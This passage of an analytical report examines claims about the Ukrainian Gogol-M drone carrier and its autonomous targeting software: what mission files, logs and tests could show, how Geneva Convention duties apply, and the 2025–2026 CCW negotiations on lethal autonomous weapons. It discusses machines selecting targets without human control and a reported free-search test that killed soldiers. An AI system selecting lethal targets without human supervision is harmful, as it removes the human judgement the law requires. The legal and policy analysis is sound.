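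With these incentives, the company and the ministry would probably have made much the same announcement after one mediocre flight as after several successful ones. They are less likely to have invented the combat use entirely, because the company's main customer was the Ukrainian military, which could find out whether any of its units had flown the aircraft. A false claim would have hurt the company's chances of winning contracts, while exaggerating a real trial would have been much less risky.

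### Why strike footage would not show who chose the target

If the company released a clear video of a Gogol-M drone diving into a parked bomber, the dive would look much the same whether a pilot steered it, a pilot picked the bomber on a screen and let the software hold the lock, or the software picked the bomber from a row of aircraft. CSIS made this point about the KUB-BLA drone in 2022. The parent group of the KUB-BLA's manufacturer compared it to Israel's Orbiter 1K drone, whose operators select the target themselves from live video.

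The mission file, the instructions that the crew loads before launch, would be much more useful. It would show whether the crew had preset one object or a class of objects, and how large an area the drone was to search. The drone's log would show which objects the software detected, how well each one matched, when it committed to the attack and whether any command arrived by radio. Both records are needed to establish how much choice the crew left to the software and how the software used it.

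Investigators can answer part of the question from recovered hardware, without the maker's cooperation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reported that Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS concluded from this and the drones' behaviour in combat that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous system. A missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone or approved its attack in flight, but a crew could still have loaded a picture of one particular target before launch.

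The same inspection would be less conclusive for Gogol-M. Andrii says the system includes communication equipment, so a wreck would probably contain a radio, but finding one would not show that anyone had used it.

An outside test could settle what the software can do. Independent observers would place several vehicles on a range, including decoys and civilian models, then block the radio link and rearrange the vehicles after launch so that the crew could not have preset the target. If the drone repeatedly hit only the right kind of vehicle, the software must have selected it. Such a test would still not prove that crews used the drone this way in May 2025. Neither the company nor the government has published any of these records or the results of such a test.

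### The record after June 2025

Searches in English and Ukrainian up to December 2026 found no later trace of Gogol-M: no contract, no unit's account of using it, no identified wreckage and no new statement from the company. The searches did not cover Russian-language sources, the company's website or Ukraine's procurement records. The lack of Russian-language sources matters most for wreckage, because a carrier lost on a long mission comes down in Russian-controlled territory, and Russian channels would probably be the first to show it. Ukrainian sightings of Russian carriers continued. In October 2026, Geekweek Interia's *Ukraińcy dopadli "statek-matkę". Przenosiła dwa dodatkowe drony* reported that Ukraine's 25th National Guard Brigade had shot down a Molniya, another Russian model, carrying two FPV drones.

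The lack of published pictures of downed Gogol-M carriers means more if the carrier flew often. At 50 a month, the company would have built 900 carriers between June 2025 and November 2026. If Russia brought down only one in ten, and each loss had a 5 per cent chance of producing an identifiable picture that reached the English or Ukrainian press, the chance of seeing no picture after 90 losses would be about 1 per cent. After three losses it would be 86 per cent. The loss rate and the 5 per cent chance are invented, but they show why the lack of pictures is evidence against mass production and heavy use, and almost no evidence against a short trial in May 2025.

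The software may also have stayed in use longer than the aircraft. Andrii told Forbes that SmartPilot was the company's main advantage and could run on drones of any size, robot boats and ground vehicles. If the armed forces bought it for a different carrier, it could be in regular use without any mention of the Gogol-M.

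## What the case means for rules on autonomous weapons

A crew that launches Gogol-M has legal duties, regardless of what happened on the missions the company announced in May 2025. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Ukraine and Russia, sets out the main ones. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons that spare civilians, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules.

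States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", they provisionally agreed that legal duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Software that spares a civilian plane may help a crew obey the law, but before launching, the crew needs good reason to trust it.

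### When a person could fulfil the duties

If a Russian bomber shares an airfield with civilian planes, the crew can confirm before launch that the aircraft in the picture is a bomber, see what is parked near it and pick an hour when few people are about. Proportionality is easier to satisfy than with most long-range weapons, because a small strike drone threatens fewer bystanders than a heavy bomb. But the crew also has to count the harm a fuelled bomber could cause by exploding.

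Calling off the attack is harder, because someone has to learn in time that the situation has changed. A crew without a radio link learns nothing after take-off. A missile crew may also be cut off, but for less time. Suppose a civilian plane lands at the base once every six hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives during a missile's 21-minute flight is about 6 per cent. During the 3.75 hours estimated for Gogol-M, it is about 46 per cent, and six more hours in ambush raise it to 80 per cent. The landing rate is invented, but the crew's knowledge would go out of date at any other rate too.

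The law requires only feasible precautions, so a crew has not necessarily broken the law if jamming cuts its link to the drone. But the crew chose the weapon knowing that it might lose contact. It can compensate before launch, for example by attacking only where civilians are unlikely to arrive once the drone is in flight.

If the crew presets a class of target, such as "bombers at this airfield", it doesn't know which bomber the software will pick. One may stand alone at the end of a taxiway and another beside the passenger terminal. The crew can judge proportionality in advance only by considering the worst case, that the drone hits the bomber nearest to civilians. That is practical for a single military apron but close to impossible for 40 km of public road. In a free search, the crew would have to know that the whole area contained only lawful targets.

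### The Red Cross limits on a Gogol-M mission

Limits on what the software may attack, where and for how long would make that advance judgement easier. The December 2025 draft listed limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of attacks. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to keep the detailed measures on human control in a later draft. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature".

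Tanks, missiles and military radars are military by nature. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can become civilian again. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the strike. Under the ICRC's rule, software could select only objects that are military by nature. Of the targets Fedorov named, parked military aircraft and air defences clearly qualify, but much "critical infrastructure" does not. A substation may power both a radar and a hospital, and a drone's camera cannot show where the electricity goes. Software could select a convoy of tanks but not a civilian lorry carrying shells on the same road, even though its load makes the lorry a lawful target.

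The restriction would apply only to autonomous weapons. If a crew presets a particular substation as the target, only the ordinary laws of war govern the strike. The proposed ban on targeting people would not affect Gogol-M's advertised targets either. It covers weapons triggered by a person's presence and target profiles that represent people. A truck's profile does not represent a person, even though the driver would die in the attack.

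The effect of the limit on duration depends on when the clock starts. If it starts at launch, a 300 km mission is long. If it starts when the software begins looking for a target, a direct strike may take only minutes, while an ambush could still take hours. The draft sets neither a maximum duration nor a starting point. For a crew worried that civilians may have arrived, the most useful measure is the time since a person last saw the target.

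Area raises a similar problem, because the area in which the drone may attack is separate from the 300 km route. A strike drone that can fly another 20 km could reach any point in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres, over 100 times the size of a 10-square-kilometre airbase. The draft would confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter". Without satellite positioning, the drone can keep to that perimeter only as accurately as it can estimate its own position. An uncorrected error of 3 km could put a neighbouring town inside the boundary the crew had drawn around the airfield.

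A limit on the number of attacks is the easiest to meet. Gogol-M carries two strike drones that can each attack once, so a mission has at most two attacks.

Supervision is the hardest requirement to meet. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that people should be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time. The December draft was more lenient, because it accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of timely deactivation by a person. A Gogol-M drone with no link could meet the draft's requirement with a timer that disarms it after an hour, but a timer can't react to a civilian plane that lands after ten minutes. The company has not described a timer or a remote stop. A timer would also prevent an ambush drone that never finds its convoy from remaining by the road as a live explosive.

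### The dispute over binding rules

Ukraine's best argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot. If a rule required a live link, the defender could make an attack unlawful by switching on a jammer. Autonomous guidance has also made attacks much more likely to succeed, according to CSIS. It could also help Ukraine make up for having less than a third of Russia's population, because an FPV drone normally occupies its pilot for the whole flight, while software could let one crew launch several missions. Ukraine is also defending itself against an invasion, and a ban that Russia ignored would hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

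These arguments are strong for a drone that bombs a preset target but weaker for one that ambushes vehicles on a road. Jamming explains why the crew has no link, but it doesn't show that the software can tell an army truck from a civilian one. Self-defence gives Ukraine the right to fight but does not loosen the rules on whom it may attack.

Campaigners argue that states will not restrain themselves under this kind of pressure unless the rules are binding. Jamming gives Russia the same argument for autonomy, and its V2U drones are probably autonomous already. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on human control and judgment, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over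 half of its 128 members. A year earlier, 42 countries had backed a joint statement to that effect, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The ICRC adds that such weapons may spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Gogol-M makes this concern more concrete, since its maker advertises cheap missions and software that is not tied to one aircraft, and software is much easier to copy than a missile.

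Russia accepts that people should control these weapons, but its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. These arguments have some merit. A timer that suits a drone waiting by a road would be dangerous in a ship's missile defences, and a drone that reliably recognises a radar may kill fewer civilians than artillery fired at the same place. But if each state sets its own standard, outsiders have to trust instructions in mission files that they will never see.

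ThePrint reported that the United States, like Russia, opposes a new binding treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the target, the area and a weapon that has passed realistic tests. A strike on one preset bomber would probably meet this requirement, and a search of a single military apron might too. Small Wars Journal objected that the policy does not make clear what "appropriate" means, especially under jamming, and asked the Pentagon to specify when the decision may be made without a person.

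Experience with an older weapon also supports the American position. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980 and can search for, track and engage targets without operator input (Sari, 2026), and existing law has evidently been adequate for it. But Phalanx defends a ship whose crew is on board and can switch it off, whereas Gogol-M's crew may be 300 km from the attack.

### Ukraine's official position and the "Terminator" claim

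Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, and that Ukraine has supported UN resolutions stressing the human role in the use of force. The article does not name the resolutions or give Ukraine's votes. Fedorov's post about Gogol-M contradicts this position if read literally, but not if a person had preset the target. A minister promoting a new weapon may also describe it differently than a diplomat in Geneva would, because their aims differ.

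According to the same article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception. This is hard to believe as written, because AI terminal guidance operates in that stage and the defence ministry has recommended six such systems for procurement. Perhaps the prohibition concerns the decision to strike rather than steering the drone.

The official position became harder to defend in June 2026, when New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 free-search test near Chasiv Yar. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* added that the drones had no video feed or other link in what he called "Terminator Mode", and that his company had not repeated the trial. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, but the Ukrainian embassy hosted the press event where he spoke, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian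 soldiers*.

If the test happened as he described, it raises a much more serious legal problem than a strike on a parked bomber does. Drones that kill everyone they find will also kill wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. The ICRC cites this danger as one reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

The missing link also makes the claim very hard to check. Small Wars Journal warned that such drones may leave no operator logs or video, and that disputed claims can still influence doctrine, procurement and diplomacy. Its own article is an example, since it bases recommendations to Washington on a test it calls unconfirmed. Most of the recommendations, such as clearer guidance and shared definitions with allies, would be sensible even if the test never took place. Accelerating American autonomy programmes, which the article lists as an option, would be a much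 worse response to a false claim.

A defence ministry may spend money to counter a rival's drones even if it thinks the claims about them are probably false. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival has the drones it claims, that countermeasures cost $100 million, and that being caught without them would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from doing nothing is $200 million, twice the price of the countermeasures, so the ministry buys them. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a drone maker's unproven announcement can affect budgets on both sides.

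Gogol-M's effect on diplomacy is harder to trace. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) linked the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine and other wars. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists at the November talks said drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few cases, but it did not identify those cases. No published account of the talks credits Gogol-M with influencing them.

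### What states agreed in Geneva

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers weapons and technology that, operating together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. It covers a system that decides which objects to attack within a class of targets set by people. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets that the attackers themselves have identified, which implies that the definition excludes a weapon confined to such a group.

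On this reading, the definition covers Gogol-M when it searches freely or looks for a preset class of target, including in an ambush. It would not cover a version that could only match one preset object. A drone that can do both but has orders to hit one particular bomber is harder to classify, though the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it would count even on that mission. So every Gogol-M flight may fall under the definition if the company's claims about ambushes are true, and perhaps none does if they are exaggerated. It doesn't matter whether anyone is aboard the bomber, because the drone is capable of killing people.

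In the EJIL: Talk! article, the legal scholar Aurel Sari warns that the new phrase "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". Gogol-M's carrier would count as part of the weapon under either wording, since the strike drones can't reach a distant target without it. Under the new wording, the company's "base stations" or a reconnaissance drone that photographed the target might count too, and states might then have to include them in legal reviews of the weapon.

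States weakened the text to reach consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the adoption. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control, and France said that limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters still needed work. For Gogol-M, such limits could determine whether a drone that finds an empty stand may look for another target. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted to move on to negotiations, while the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with time for more legal and technical work.

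The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on new rules, and around 100 countries supported binding ones, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

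The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference chair, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, called it a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". States did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it, and either Russia or Ukraine could decline.
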